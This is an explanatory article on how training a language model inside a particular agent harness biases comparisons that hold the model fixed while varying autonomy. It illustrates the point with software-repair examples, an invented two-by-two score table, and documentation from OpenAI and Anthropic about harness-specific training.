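# How training inside agent harnesses affects comparisons that hold the AI model fixed

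## What does a fixed-model comparison hold fixed?

A fixed-model comparison is an experiment that runs one AI language model in two or more software arrangements, called arms, and compares the scores. Researchers use it to find out what an arrangement contributes by itself. Many of these experiments concern autonomy. They compare, for example, how many software bugs a model repairs in an autonomous arm, where it chooses each action and decides when to stop, and in a bounded arm, where code or a person fixes the steps. Every arm runs the same model, but whether the arrangement explains the whole difference in score depends on how developers trained the model and on what exactly stays the same when the arrangement changes.

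### Models and how developers train them

A language model is a function. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on the software around models, writes it as y = LM(c), where c is the context and y is the output. The context is all the text the model receives in one call, and nothing carries over to the next call unless a program puts it into the next context. The function's output depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights, and in a careful experiment "the same model" means the same checkpoint.

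In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. A checkpoint that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can continue a document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Researchers often use the term loosely. In *SWE-agent*, for example, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) call GPT-4 Turbo a "base LM", although OpenAI had already trained it as a chat assistant.

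Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning is one of its two main methods. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question with a good answer, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. For agent work, an example can be a whole transcript, with the task and each command followed by the computer's output. This makes the model more likely to write text in that form, down to the punctuation of the commands.

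In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times without being given the answer, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For bug repair, the grader can be a set of software tests. Agentic post-training applies either method to multi-step tasks in which the model calls tools and receives the results.

### Tools and the harness

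A model only writes text, so changing a file or running a program requires other software that reads the text and acts on it. A tool call is output that requests such an action, and a tool schema specifies the names, parameters and format the call must follow. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool called "shell". Its schema, printed in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), requires a command and allows a working directory and a time limit. To read a project's introductory file, the model writes a structured record containing the tool's name and the command. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the earlier text, and sends all of it back to the model.

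The software that does this work is the harness, which some papers call a scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI agents on medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. C builds the context: it selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that go to the model. U executes the model's action, collects the result and updates the record. T determines when the run ends. The record, or state s, holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the task environment and the remaining budget. Until T calls a halt, the harness repeats

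c = C(s),  a ~ π(· | c),  (o, s′) ~ U(s, a)

where π is the model's probability distribution over responses, a is the response drawn from it, o is the observation that comes back and s′ is the new state. The weights enter only the middle step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, complain that a published score nonetheless usually carries the model's name and leaves out the harness, even though parsing, retries, summaries and stopping are all harness decisions. Wang and colleagues treat an agent as the pair of model and harness.

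By this definition, a bounded arm also has a harness. The shortest possible harness gives the model one question in one context, takes one answer, and stops.

### One repair task in four arms

Software repair is a common test bed for these comparisons. The system being tested receives a written issue and a code repository, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has 2,294 such tasks from real Python projects and uses tests to decide whether each patch works. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from sqlfluff, a program that checks the style of database queries. Its rule L060 recommends the function COALESCE over IFNULL and NVL, and the repair should make the warning name whichever of those two the query contains.

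**The autonomous loop.** mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is the command line. According to Shekhar Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), its instructions require every response to contain a passage of reasoning and "exactly ONE bash code block with ONE command". The model might start by searching the repository for "L060". The harness runs the search and adds the matches to the conversation. The model might then print the rule's file, write a short script that triggers the warning, edit the file and run the script again. The model chooses these steps and their order. If a response breaks the format, the harness adds an error message and the loop continues. The run ends when a command prints a set completion phrase or when the run reaches its cost or step limit.

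Other autonomous harnesses require different text for the same job. The older SWE-agent has a file viewer that shows at most 100 lines at a time, takes each edit as a range of line numbers plus the replacement, and shortens all but the last five results to one line each, whereas mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history. EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic*, an evaluation package, mirrors the mini-SWE-agent loop but by default uses formal tool calls instead of code blocks. In Codex, a plain message with no tool call signals that the work is finished, but the same message would be a format error under the instructions that Gulati quotes.

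**The single call.** A search program ranks the repository's files by the words they share with the issue, and the harness puts the issue and the top files into one prompt. The model writes a patch, and the run ends. If the search missed the file that defines L060, the model cannot look for it. The output format can also be awkward. In a standard diff, each chunk's header gives the number of lines that change, so the model has to commit to a count before writing the code, as Anthropic notes in *Building effective agents*.

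**The fixed workflow.** Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems that run models and tools through "predefined code paths". Xia and colleagues built one with phases for locating, repairing and testing. The model first receives the issue and an outline of the repository's folders and lists suspicious files. It then receives skeletons of those files, mostly class and function headers, and writes a shorter list of places to examine. Next it receives the full code of those places and names the lines to edit. It then receives those lines with the surrounding code and writes an edit as a pair of snippets, the old code and the new. In a separate call, the model writes a test script that prints one of three set messages, depending on whether the bug is still there. Ordinary code then runs the tests and picks among the candidate patches. The workflow never prompts the model to revise a patch that failed.

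Several coding products have a plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval before writing code. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* contrasts this with agent mode, which starts implementing at once. Plan mode limits the model to reading and ends in a structured plan for the user to review. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* explains that, in a similar product, the software filters the list of tools down to the read-only ones, so the restriction changes the model's input as well as what it can do. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a version that also asks the user questions, for instance about a choice of architecture. For L060, the model would read the rule, perhaps ask whether the wording of other warnings should change too, and describe the edit in prose. Once the user agrees, implementation can begin, often in the same loop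 as before.

The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) divides repair into five functions: preparing the repository, locating the fault, writing the fix, validating it and choosing a final patch. Systems may run these in order or interleave them. The four arms spread the functions differently among the model, code and a person, so the model reads and writes quite different text in each arm.

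| Arm | Text the model receives | Text the model must produce | What settles the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous loop | Instructions, tool descriptions, the issue, then earlier commands and their results | One command or tool call at a time, then a stop signal | The model, within limits on cost or steps |
| Single call | The issue and the files that a search program ranks highest | A complete patch | Nothing; the run is over |
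| Fixed workflow | A fresh prompt for each step, with the material for that step | A file list, edit locations, paired snippets, a test script | Code, in the same order every time |
| Plan for approval | The issue, read-only tools, the results of reading, the user's answers | Requests to read, questions, a plan in prose | A person, after the plan |

Comparisons of workflows and agents sometimes include differences unrelated to autonomy. *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025) compares two ways of repairing syntax errors in hardware code. The fixed flow gives the model a large prompt full of expert advice and loops over compiler errors. The agent gets little more than the broken code, a goal and three tools. A gap between the two therefore measures the combined effect of freedom and expert advice, whichever model is used.

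### What researchers hope to isolate

Experimenters hold the model fixed because models differ a great deal. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, and variation between repeated runs for 18%. An experiment that used a stronger model in one arm than in the other would mostly measure the difference between the models.

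A fixed-model comparison holds the weights and the test conditions constant, while nearly all the text around the task changes. Wang and colleagues used the same checkpoint, tasks, serving software, context window, one-hour deadline and random seeds throughout. They let each harness keep its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules, because those are part of what is being compared.

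Researchers hold the model fixed so that they can credit a gap in results to the harness design. Yang and colleagues, who "assume a fixed LM", tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. It solved 2.67% of the tasks in a single call with retrieved files, 11% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% in a loop with the SWE-agent interface. The gain from the loop is large, but the comparison did not hold spending constant. The average solved task cost $0.13 in the single call and $1.67 in SWE-agent.

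Scores can also differ between two arms that are both autonomous. *LAGO* (2026), a paper on reusable agent skills, compared two existing agent harnesses using one frozen model on the same 150 repair tasks. Mini-SWE-agent solved 49.3% and Terminus 2 solved 57.3%. An eight-point gap between an autonomous loop and a bounded arm may therefore have little to do with autonomy.

In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), Qwen models with more than 2 billion weights had pass rates 24.0 to 65.3 percentage points higher in an agent loop than in a chat-only mode. The 2-billion-weight models gained little because they could not reliably follow the tool-calling protocol. The benefit of the loop therefore depended on how well a checkpoint could write a particular format, and formats are among the things post-training teaches.

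### Identical weights, unequal practice

In the variance figures from Wang and colleagues, the remaining 12% is interaction, meaning that some harnesses suited some models better than others. This share is as large as the harness's own, so the harness's effect depended on the model. In a separate experiment that illustrates such a mismatch, they hid the tools behind a search function and required the model to use each one through a general-purpose call. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but then called them directly by name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, and the model used three times as many tokens for the same score. The experiment does not establish where the habit came from, but training is the most likely explanation.

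Developers can post-train a model inside any of the arms being compared. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation for a training software package, describes reinforcement learning inside the mini-SWE-agent loop, where the model inspects, edits and tests a repository until it submits or runs out of turns, and tests grade the patch. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a set of reasoning models, researchers instead used a pipeline in the style of Xia and colleagues and applied reinforcement learning directly to writing the patch, with no tool use or action planning. In both cases the harness shapes the training data. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning through agent harnesses, states that model and harness jointly determine the trajectory, which is the record of actions and results that the training algorithm learns from. On PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the developers recommend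 their minimal loop to people who train models and "don't want to overfit to a specific agent scaffold".

Suppose a researcher runs a checkpoint from the PSRL procedure in both the mini-SWE-agent loop and a fixed locate-edit-test workflow. The weights are identical in both arms, but they have been through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning in the loop's format and none in the workflow's. If the loop wins by ten points, part of the gap may come from the model's freedom to choose each step and part from its training in that format, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these effects. A checkpoint from the Nemotron-Cascade procedure would instead start with an advantage in the workflow.

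## When is a model's training a confound, and when is it part of what is compared?

Running two checkpoints in both arms, one trained for the autonomous arm and one for the bounded arm, gives four scores that can separate the effect of giving the model more freedom from the effect of training. Both checkpoints start from the same checkpoint and get equal training budgets, so they differ only in the arm they were trained for. Let Y(a, t) be the score in arm a of a checkpoint trained for arm t, where A is the autonomous arm and B is the bounded arm. For example, Y(B, A) is the score of a checkpoint trained in an agent loop and run in a bounded setup such as a fixed workflow.

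The notation is adapted from medical statistics. In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2020) write Yᵃ for the outcome a patient would have under treatment a. A patient who receives a new heart cannot also go without one, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Software is easier, because a researcher can copy a checkpoint and run it in both arms on the same tasks. The missing scores are usually those of a differently trained checkpoint that nobody produced.

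### An invented example

Suppose the four scores, as percentages of tasks solved, are as follows. The numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and real scores would also have sampling error.

| | Checkpoint trained for the autonomous arm | Checkpoint trained for the bounded arm |
|---|---|---|
| Run in the autonomous arm | Y(A, A) = 60 | Y(A, B) = 52 |
| Run in the bounded arm | Y(B, A) = 50 | Y(B, B) = 56 |
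| Gap, autonomous minus bounded | +10 | −4 |

A researcher who has only the loop-trained checkpoint finds that autonomy raises the score by 10 points. A colleague who has only the workflow-trained checkpoint runs the same two arms on the same tasks and finds that autonomy lowers it by 4. Neither has made a mistake, and their results average +3. If each arm instead runs the checkpoint trained for it, the autonomous arm scores 60 and the workflow arm 56, a gap of +4.

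The interaction is the amount by which the gap changes with the training, here 10 − (−4) = 14. Each fixed-model gap equals the average gap plus or minus half of the interaction:

10 = 3 + 7

−4 = 3 − 7

The 7 is also the average number of points a checkpoint gains by running in the arm it trained in. Checkpoints average (60 + 56) / 2 = 58 in that arm and (50 + 52) / 2 = 51 in the other. This gain is harness fit, and in a fixed-model comparison all of it counts in favor of the arm the checkpoint trained in.

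Papers use the word "interaction" for different numbers calculated from the same four scores. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) defines every effect in a two-by-two experiment as the mean of one half of the outcomes minus the mean of the other half, so the interaction here would be 7 points. In the decomposition that Wang and colleagues use for models and harnesses, the interaction is how far each pair's score lies from what the model's average and the harness's average together predict, which is 3.5 points in every cell here.

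The 4-point gap under matched training breaks down differently, with 3 points coming from the harnesses and 1 from the checkpoints. Harness fit cancels because both arms have it. The loop-trained checkpoint averages 55 across the two arms, and the workflow-trained one averages 54. Training in one arm may produce a slightly better model overall, and under matched training that improvement counts in the arm's favour.

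### Which gap answers which question

The three gaps measure different things, and much of the disagreement over fixed-model comparisons comes from using one gap to answer a question that requires another.

| Question | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which arm should a team deploy with the checkpoint it has today? | Y(A, t) − Y(B, t) for that checkpoint | +10 or −4 |
| What could each design reach with training of its own? | Y(A, A) − Y(B, B) | +4 |
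| What difference does the arm make on average over training histories? | The mean of Y(A, t) − Y(B, t) over t | +3 with equal weights |

A team deploying the loop-trained checkpoint without being able to retrain it should go by the full +10. It should not subtract the 7 points of harness fit, because the people who use the system get those points too. The team is choosing between two complete systems, this checkpoint in a loop and this checkpoint in a workflow, and the checkpoint's training is part of both. For the same reason, a team with the other checkpoint should choose the workflow. A team with both checkpoints should pick the best of the four cells, which is the loop-trained checkpoint in the loop.

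Zhang and colleagues argue that an evaluation meant to rank models has to isolate the model's share of the credit. They accept that a deployed agent is always a model plus a harness, which can make dividing the credit seem artificial. They also note that people read the same benchmark score as a property of the model, of the benchmark, or of the whole agent, and they consider only the last reading well-defined. Under that reading, the +10 is a valid difference between two agents.

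*CoTrace* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents together with their harness, reports that a checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in the harness that had evolved alongside it. Because the weights are the same in both runs, the paper concludes that the difference "isolates the runtime's contribution". That is true for this checkpoint, but the starting checkpoint and a reinforcement-trained one gained less from moving to their own adopted harnesses, so the runtime has no single contribution. The paper also attributes a substantial part of its training gains to the particular pairing of model and harness.

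**Giving each design its own training.** A company that is choosing between a loop and a workflow for a product, and will post-train its model either way, needs the +4 gap, which compares the two designs after each has had its own training. The fixed-model gap from the loop-trained checkpoint is +10, which is 6 points too high because the workflow would have gained 6 points (56 − 50) from its own training. The gap from the workflow-trained checkpoint is −4, which is 8 points too low because the loop would have gained 8 points (60 − 52) from its own training. This second error is large enough to reverse the answer.

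Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, put this on a formal footing. They measure an agent by its return, which is its expected reward less a penalty for departing from the behaviour of a reference model. For a checkpoint θ in a harness h they prove that

J(θ, h) = C(h) − M(θ, h)

where J is the return. C is the harness's ceiling, the highest return that any model could get in it. M is the mismatch, the return that this checkpoint loses through choices that fall short of the best ones. M is proportional to the divergence between the checkpoint's action probabilities and the optimal ones, averaged over the situations the checkpoint actually gets into. Training in a fixed harness changes only M, whereas a change of harness can move both terms. A frozen checkpoint therefore does better in a new harness only if the ceiling rises by more than the mismatch does.

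They tested this with a 2-billion-weight Qwen model on small web-page tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, which are simple enough for a program to compute the best possible behaviour exactly. They took a checkpoint trained in a harness that allows one action per decision and moved it to a harness that also allows two clicks in one decision. The ceiling rose slightly, the mismatch rose about ten times as much, and the success rate fell, so a fixed-model comparison would have rejected the new harness. They then trained two copies of the checkpoint further by equal amounts, one in each harness. The copy trained in the new harness did better than both the original checkpoint and the copy trained in the old harness.

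The researchers repeated the test with other pairs drawn from six harnesses. Nine moves to a new harness lowered performance with frozen weights but could in principle still lead to a gain after further training there. After that training, the agent beat the original in all seven moves that raised the ceiling and gained nothing in the two that lowered it. The size of the loss with frozen weights barely predicted the eventual gain (rank correlation 0.17). Predictions made from ceilings and mismatches before the further training reached a rank correlation of 0.95 on the eight moves for which the researchers recorded a prediction. The gains are measured against the original agent without extra training, so some of them may come from the extra training alone, although the two moves that gained nothing also included further training. All six harnesses let the model choose its next action, so the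 experiment has no bounded arm. It does show that comparing harnesses with frozen weights can be a very poor guide to how they compare when the model has trained in each one.

Matched training doesn't measure the ceilings. To extend the invented example, suppose the best possible model would score 64 in the loop and 66 in the workflow. The trained checkpoints score 60 and 56, so the loop wins even though the workflow has the higher ceiling. A larger training budget might close the workflow's 10-point shortfall. Any estimate of what each design could reach therefore depends on the training budget, and often on the training method.

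Mu and colleagues also estimated ceilings for real coding harnesses. The best behaviour can't be computed in these harnesses, so they used a stronger model as a stand-in for it. They ran a frozen Qwen3.5-9B in five harnesses. Terminus 2 had the highest accuracy, 64.1%, because its estimated mismatch was the smallest. Mini-SWE-agent came second with 59.8% but had the highest estimated ceiling. On these numbers, Terminus 2 is the better choice for a team that can't train the model, while mini-SWE-agent might be a better starting point for one that can. But the estimates rest on decisions from only three tasks, and the error ranges of the two accuracies overlap.

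**Averaging over training histories.** The claim that "autonomy improves software repair" is usually about models in general. The +3 is a general estimate of this kind, but it weights both training histories equally, and other weights give other results. If 90% of the checkpoints in use had trained in loops, the average would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = +8.6. If two in seven had, it would be zero. Hernán and Robins point out that a treatment's average effect depends on the population's mix of characteristics that alter the effect. For language models, training history is one of those characteristics, so a claim about the average has to state which models it averages over. Mu and colleagues accordingly advise evaluators to run several checkpoints in each harness.

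### Confounding, interaction and limited generality

Whether harness fit is a confound, as researchers often call it, depends on the research question. Two other ideas also get confused with confounding.

In medicine, confounding means that the groups being compared already differed in ways that affect the outcome. In one of Hernán and Robins's examples, 75% of patients in severe condition receive a heart transplant, compared with 50% of the others. A raw comparison of death rates would therefore attribute to the transplant some deaths that are due to the patients' condition. In a fixed-model comparison, both arms run identical copies of the checkpoint on identical tasks, so the checkpoint's training cannot be a confound if the question is which arm it does better in.

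Experimenters also use "confound" more broadly, for a second difference that always comes along with the one under study. Harness fit is a confound in this sense when the question goes beyond the checkpoint tested. When a researcher runs only the loop-trained checkpoint, the autonomous arm always has a model trained for it and the bounded arm never does. The own-training question needs each arm to have a model that fits it. The averaging question needs each arm to have a fitting model equally often, or in whatever proportion the population has. The one-checkpoint experiment meets neither requirement, so training is a confound for both questions, and the +10 combines the effect of the arm with the effect of fit.

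Hernán and Robins describe a similar scenario. Two randomized trials follow the same written protocol for an operation, in identical populations. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many die. Randomization rules out confounding in the medical sense, but the protocol did not specify who operates on whom, so the trials tested different versions of "surgery". Similarly, a protocol that requires the same model in both arms does not specify how much practice the model has had with each arm's setup. In the invented example, the loop-trained checkpoint is like an experienced surgeon in one arm and a novice in the other.

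Unlike confounding, an interaction is a fact about models and harnesses, so better experimental design doesn't remove it. If the four scores in the example were true, the arm's effect would depend on the training, and a perfect study would find the same 14 points. Training more checkpoints removes the confounding and makes the interaction visible.

Some interactions depend on the scoring scale. Suppose a strong model scores 80 in a loop and 72 in a workflow, and a weak one scores 40 and 36. The loop's advantage is 8 points for the strong model and 4 for the weak one, an interaction of 4 points, but the loop's score is about 1.11 times the workflow's for both. Such a difference may reflect only the models' general strength, not their fit with the harness. The interaction in the table is more serious because the gap changes sign, and no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make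 autonomy help both checkpoints.

A table of existing models is also not enough to show that training interacts with the arm. Zhang and colleagues recommend a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, and others have measured interactions of this type. But models from different developers differ in size, data and much else besides training format. Hernán and Robins separate effect modification, where an effect differs between groups, from interaction, where a researcher could change the effect by intervening on a second factor. In their example, transplants do more harm to Romans than to Greeks because the surgery in Rome is worse, so changing a patient's nationality would not help. Likewise, if autonomy adds 10 points for one company's model and nothing for another's, training format may only be correlated with whatever causes the difference. The Y(a, t) notation assumes a stronger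 design, in which researchers start from one checkpoint and vary only the arm it trains in.

The third idea is limited generality. The +10 is a correct result for one checkpoint, but it would be a mistake to assume it holds for another. Hernán and Robins call this problem transportability, and it also applies beyond training. A gap measured on Python repairs may not hold for medical records, and a gap at one spending limit may not hold at another. A researcher with a single checkpoint can still report a valid result if the claim is limited to that checkpoint. Limited generality becomes a confounding problem only when the claim is about the arm itself and the checkpoint has favoured one side.

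### The missing neutral history

A sceptic can object that "the effect of architecture alone", which these comparisons aim to find, may not refer to any quantity if a model must be trained before it can score anything. Measuring that effect seems to require a model whose training favours neither arm, and no such model exists. Every instruction-tuned checkpoint has learned some format, and even a base model has been shaped by its pretraining text.

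An example from Hernán and Robins supports the sceptic. They imagine Zeus gaining 20 kilograms by the age of 40. If he gains them by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, and if he gains them by eating more, he doesn't. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" then has no definite value, because it depends on how he gains them. Similarly, a researcher can give a system autonomy only by putting a particular checkpoint in the loop, and with the four invented scores, whether autonomy helps depends on the checkpoint.

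The ceiling in Mu and colleagues' equation also depends on training history, even though it is a property of the harness and the objective and doesn't depend on the weights of the checkpoint being tested. The objective penalises departures from a reference model, which in the web experiments was the frozen starting checkpoint, so a different starting checkpoint could give the same harness a different ceiling. One of their harnesses adds only instructions and no new actions, but it still raised the ceiling in three cases because the instructions changed the reference model's behaviour. In the coding experiment, the ceiling also depends on a stand-in model with its own training history.

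The objection holds against the unqualified claim that autonomy adds a certain number of points, but not against the questions in the table, because each of them names its training histories. It also doesn't imply that every detail of a history matters. Hernán and Robins point out that a study of exercise need not say whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because experts agree that it makes no difference. Treatments need only be precise enough that the remaining vagueness doesn't change the result. Researchers can check whether the training history is a harmless detail of this kind. If autonomy adds between 8 and 11 points for every plausible history, "autonomy adds about 10 points" is a fair summary. If the effect ranges from +10 to −4 depending on the history, it needs to be reported separately for each one.

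Comparing a loop with a workflow for a model without any habits would not help anyone choose between them, because nobody can train or deploy that model. Some writers would still prefer to ask about the architecture in the abstract, because it is useful to know that something works even if nobody can say exactly how. Hernán and Robins answer a similar argument about obesity by pointing out that studies comparing obese and non-obese people at one moment implicitly estimate what would happen if obese people became thin overnight, which no doctor can bring about.

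## How does training inside a harness tie a model to it?

The example with four invented scores was based on the assumption that a checkpoint does better in the arm it trained in. Documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic gives that assumption some support for commercial models, since both companies link their models' training to particular tools. They disclose little about the training itself, so an account of the mechanism has to draw on how reinforcement learning works and on cases where a model has trouble in another developer's harness.

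### What developers disclose

GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained further for coding. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) that the model is "not a drop-in replacement for GPT-5" because it needs very different prompts. The guide advises developers to give it only two tools, a terminal and apply_patch, a text format for editing files. It recommends apply_patch "to match the training distribution", meaning the kinds of text the model saw in training. OpenAI also trained the model to use the Codex command-line program's planning tool. So the model was trained with at least part of Codex, its native harness (the one its developer ships for it).

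OpenAI is more explicit about a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In its *Model guidance*, it describes the model as optimised for "Codex or similar environments" and says it trained mainly with a terminal tool and learned to excel at the apply_patch format. Developers can add other tools, such as a code search engine, but OpenAI expects these to need more tuning and experimentation.

Gabriel Chua, who works with outside developers at OpenAI, has said plainly that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." Chua lists tool use, execution loops, checking their own work, and compaction (shortening a long history so that a run can continue) among the things the models learn this way. Simon Willison quoted Chua in February 2026 on his software blog, on the page *26 posts tagged “codex-cli”*, and called this the first such acknowledgement he had seen from inside OpenAI. Chua doesn't describe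 the training method or give a figure for how much of the training took place in Codex.

Anthropic publishes tool schemas for five common jobs: running shell commands, editing files, keeping notes, and controlling a desktop or a browser. In *How tool use works*, it calls these schemas "trained-in" and says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these tool signatures. Anthropic claims that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with a custom tool that does the same job. Developers cannot change the schema of the file-editing tool, which is built into the model, according to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*. The company has issued new versions of this tool alongside new model generations, including one in March 2025 that had the same capabilities as its predecessor but was optimised for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Even before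 today's coding agents, Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, a page from the time of Claude 3, warned that an earlier way of writing tool calls might perform worse because it was not optimised for those models.

None of these pages mentions training inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, whose edit tool uses different field names from the published one. Many developers believe that Anthropic trains Claude models in Claude Code or something close to it, which is a reasonable inference, but Anthropic's documentation does not confirm it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked how closely the Claude Code team works with the people who train the models. Cat Wu answered that the groups work closely together and often discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do, but she did not describe the training environment.

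Both companies also have a commercial interest in steering developers towards their own tools, and neither publishes scores comparing a tool the model was trained on with an equivalent custom one. The documentation is good evidence that the training was specific to certain formats, but it doesn't show how many points a model gains from using them.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning in a harness repeats a cycle. The example is again the sqlfluff repair, run in an autonomous loop where procedure C builds the context, U executes the model's action and T ends the run.

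1. **Task.** The training software makes a fresh copy of the repository and hands the harness the issue about rule L060.
2. **Run.** C builds the first context, and the model writes a response, perhaps a call that searches for "L060".
3. **Tool results.** U runs the search, C puts the matches into the next context, and the exchange continues until T ends the run.
4. **Reward.** A grader runs the tests and returns a reward R, which is 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't.
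5. **Weight update.** The training algorithm compares R with b, the average reward over several attempts at the same task, and moves the weights in the direction

Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

Here cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the model's response, and ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ) is the change in the weights that most raises the probability of that response in that context. If two of four attempts pass the tests, b is 0.5. The update then weights every response in a passing run by +0.5 and every response in a failing run by −0.5. It excludes tool results because the model didn't write them. This is the simplest textbook version of the method. Practical algorithms add refinements, such as limits on the size of each update, and commercial developers rarely publish their algorithms in full.

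The reward depends only on whether the bug is gone, but the update applies to everything the model wrote during the run, including the field names and punctuation of each edit and the message that ended the run. The harness is not updated in this step, but it affects every term in the formula. C determines the contexts, U determines whether a response has any effect, and T determines when grading happens. So besides learning to repair software, a model can learn the harness's tool-call format, its tolerance for errors, its signal for the end of a turn and how it trims the context.

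### Tool-call formats and forgiven errors

If two attempts contain the same good repair but only one writes it in a form that U can read, only that attempt passes the tests. Over many tasks, the update makes the model more likely to use the accepted form. Accepted forms differ considerably between harnesses. In *Better Models* (2026), the developer Armin Ronacher describes the edit tools of Claude Code and of Pi, an open-source coding harness. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation describes two others.

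| Edit tool | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published text editor | A flat record with a command name, `path`, `old_str` and `new_str` |
| Claude Code | A flat record with `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all` |
| Codex's apply_patch | A plain-text patch, with a plus or minus sign before each line to add or remove |
| Pi | `path` and a list called `edits`, in which each item holds an `oldText` and a `newText` |

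OpenAI recommends that developers who replace the terminal with more specialised tools keep the names, arguments and output close to those of the underlying command, because that is what the model practised on. Results from an unfamiliar search tool, however, should look different from ordinary text search results, so that the model doesn't fall back into old habits. Instructions can override some of this practice. OpenAI reports that providing a dedicated tool for git, a program that tracks versions of code, and instructing the model to use it completely stopped the model from running git through the terminal.

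Whether training removes a formatting error depends on what the error costs. Suppose a model adds an invented field to an edit with probability p. Runs with the extra field earn an average reward of R₁, and runs without it earn R₀, so the expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. If the weights control p through its log-odds z, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the derivative of the expected reward with respect to z is

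p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

This is the average push that training gives the habit. If p = 0.1 and R₀ = 0.6, which are again invented numbers, a harness that ends the run at the first malformed call makes R₁ equal to 0 and the push −0.054. In a harness that returns an error message and allows another try, most runs recover and only a few hit the step limit, so R₁ might be 0.55 and the push −0.0045, which is 12 times weaker. A harness that silently deletes the extra field makes R₁ equal to R₀, so the push is zero.

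A lenient harness can explain why an error survives reinforcement learning, but not where the error came from. It can come from supervised fine-tuning, where a successful transcript that contains a stray field trains the model to write one. Developers can prevent this by cleaning the transcripts or by making the training harness stricter than the product's harness.

Claude Code appears to be very lenient about malformed tool calls. Anthropic doesn't publish the source code, but Ronacher examined the compressed program that users install. He found that it accepts `old_str` in place of `old_string` and `path` in place of `file_path`, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken character codes and discards fields it doesn't recognise. It also detects tool calls that leak into the visible text and prompts the model to try again. Anthropic hasn't made public whether its training environment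 accepts the same errors.

### When to end a turn

Harnesses also differ in what ends a run. In Codex and in the loop that Anthropic documents, a message without a tool call normally ends the run, while mini-SWE-agent uses a different signal.

Some harnesses end a run when the model sends a message without a tool call. Arize, a company that makes monitoring software for AI agents, calls this an implicit finish and considers it a pattern shaped by Claude. Claude models usually announce an action and call the tool in the same message, so a message without a call nearly always means the work is done. OpenAI's GPT models of 2023 and 2024 often announced a search in one message and made the call in the next, so an implicit-finish loop ended the run before the search. A benchmark would record that as a failed task even if the model could have completed it.

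Training can produce either habit. If T ends the run when the model announces an action without taking it, the grader finds no repair, R is 0, and the update makes such announcements rarer. If the harness instead waits for a special finishing command, as mini-SWE-agent does, the announcement uses up at most one step. A checkpoint trained in a harness that waits could then stop too early in one that doesn't, although its ability to repair code would be unchanged.

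To test how much this still matters, an engineer at Arize built three small harnesses. The first used the implicit finish. The second required a call to a finishing tool and checked the work before accepting it. The third checked for an announcement with little or nothing after it and, if it found one, told the model to carry on. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B each ran 13 tasks in each harness, for 117 runs in all. Every run completed. The third harness caught two premature stops, both by GPT-4o, though the engineer had expected many more.

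The test is too small to rank the three designs. The engineer checked nine results for correctness in each harness, and three were right with the implicit finish, compared with four in each of the others. A run counted as complete if its loop exited normally. That also happens when the model stops prematurely in the implicit-finish harness, so the perfect completion rate doesn't rule out premature stops there. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4o's habit had become much rarer, and that a mismatch between a model family and a stopping rule can fade within a couple of years.

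In an earlier run of the same test, the engineer at first mistook a low step limit for a mismatch between the model and the harness. Claude hit the limit on two of the three longest tasks in all three harnesses, and he began to write that the model had outgrown Claude Code's design. But he had allowed only 15 steps for tasks with 10 to 15 parts. When he raised the limit, Claude finished every task.

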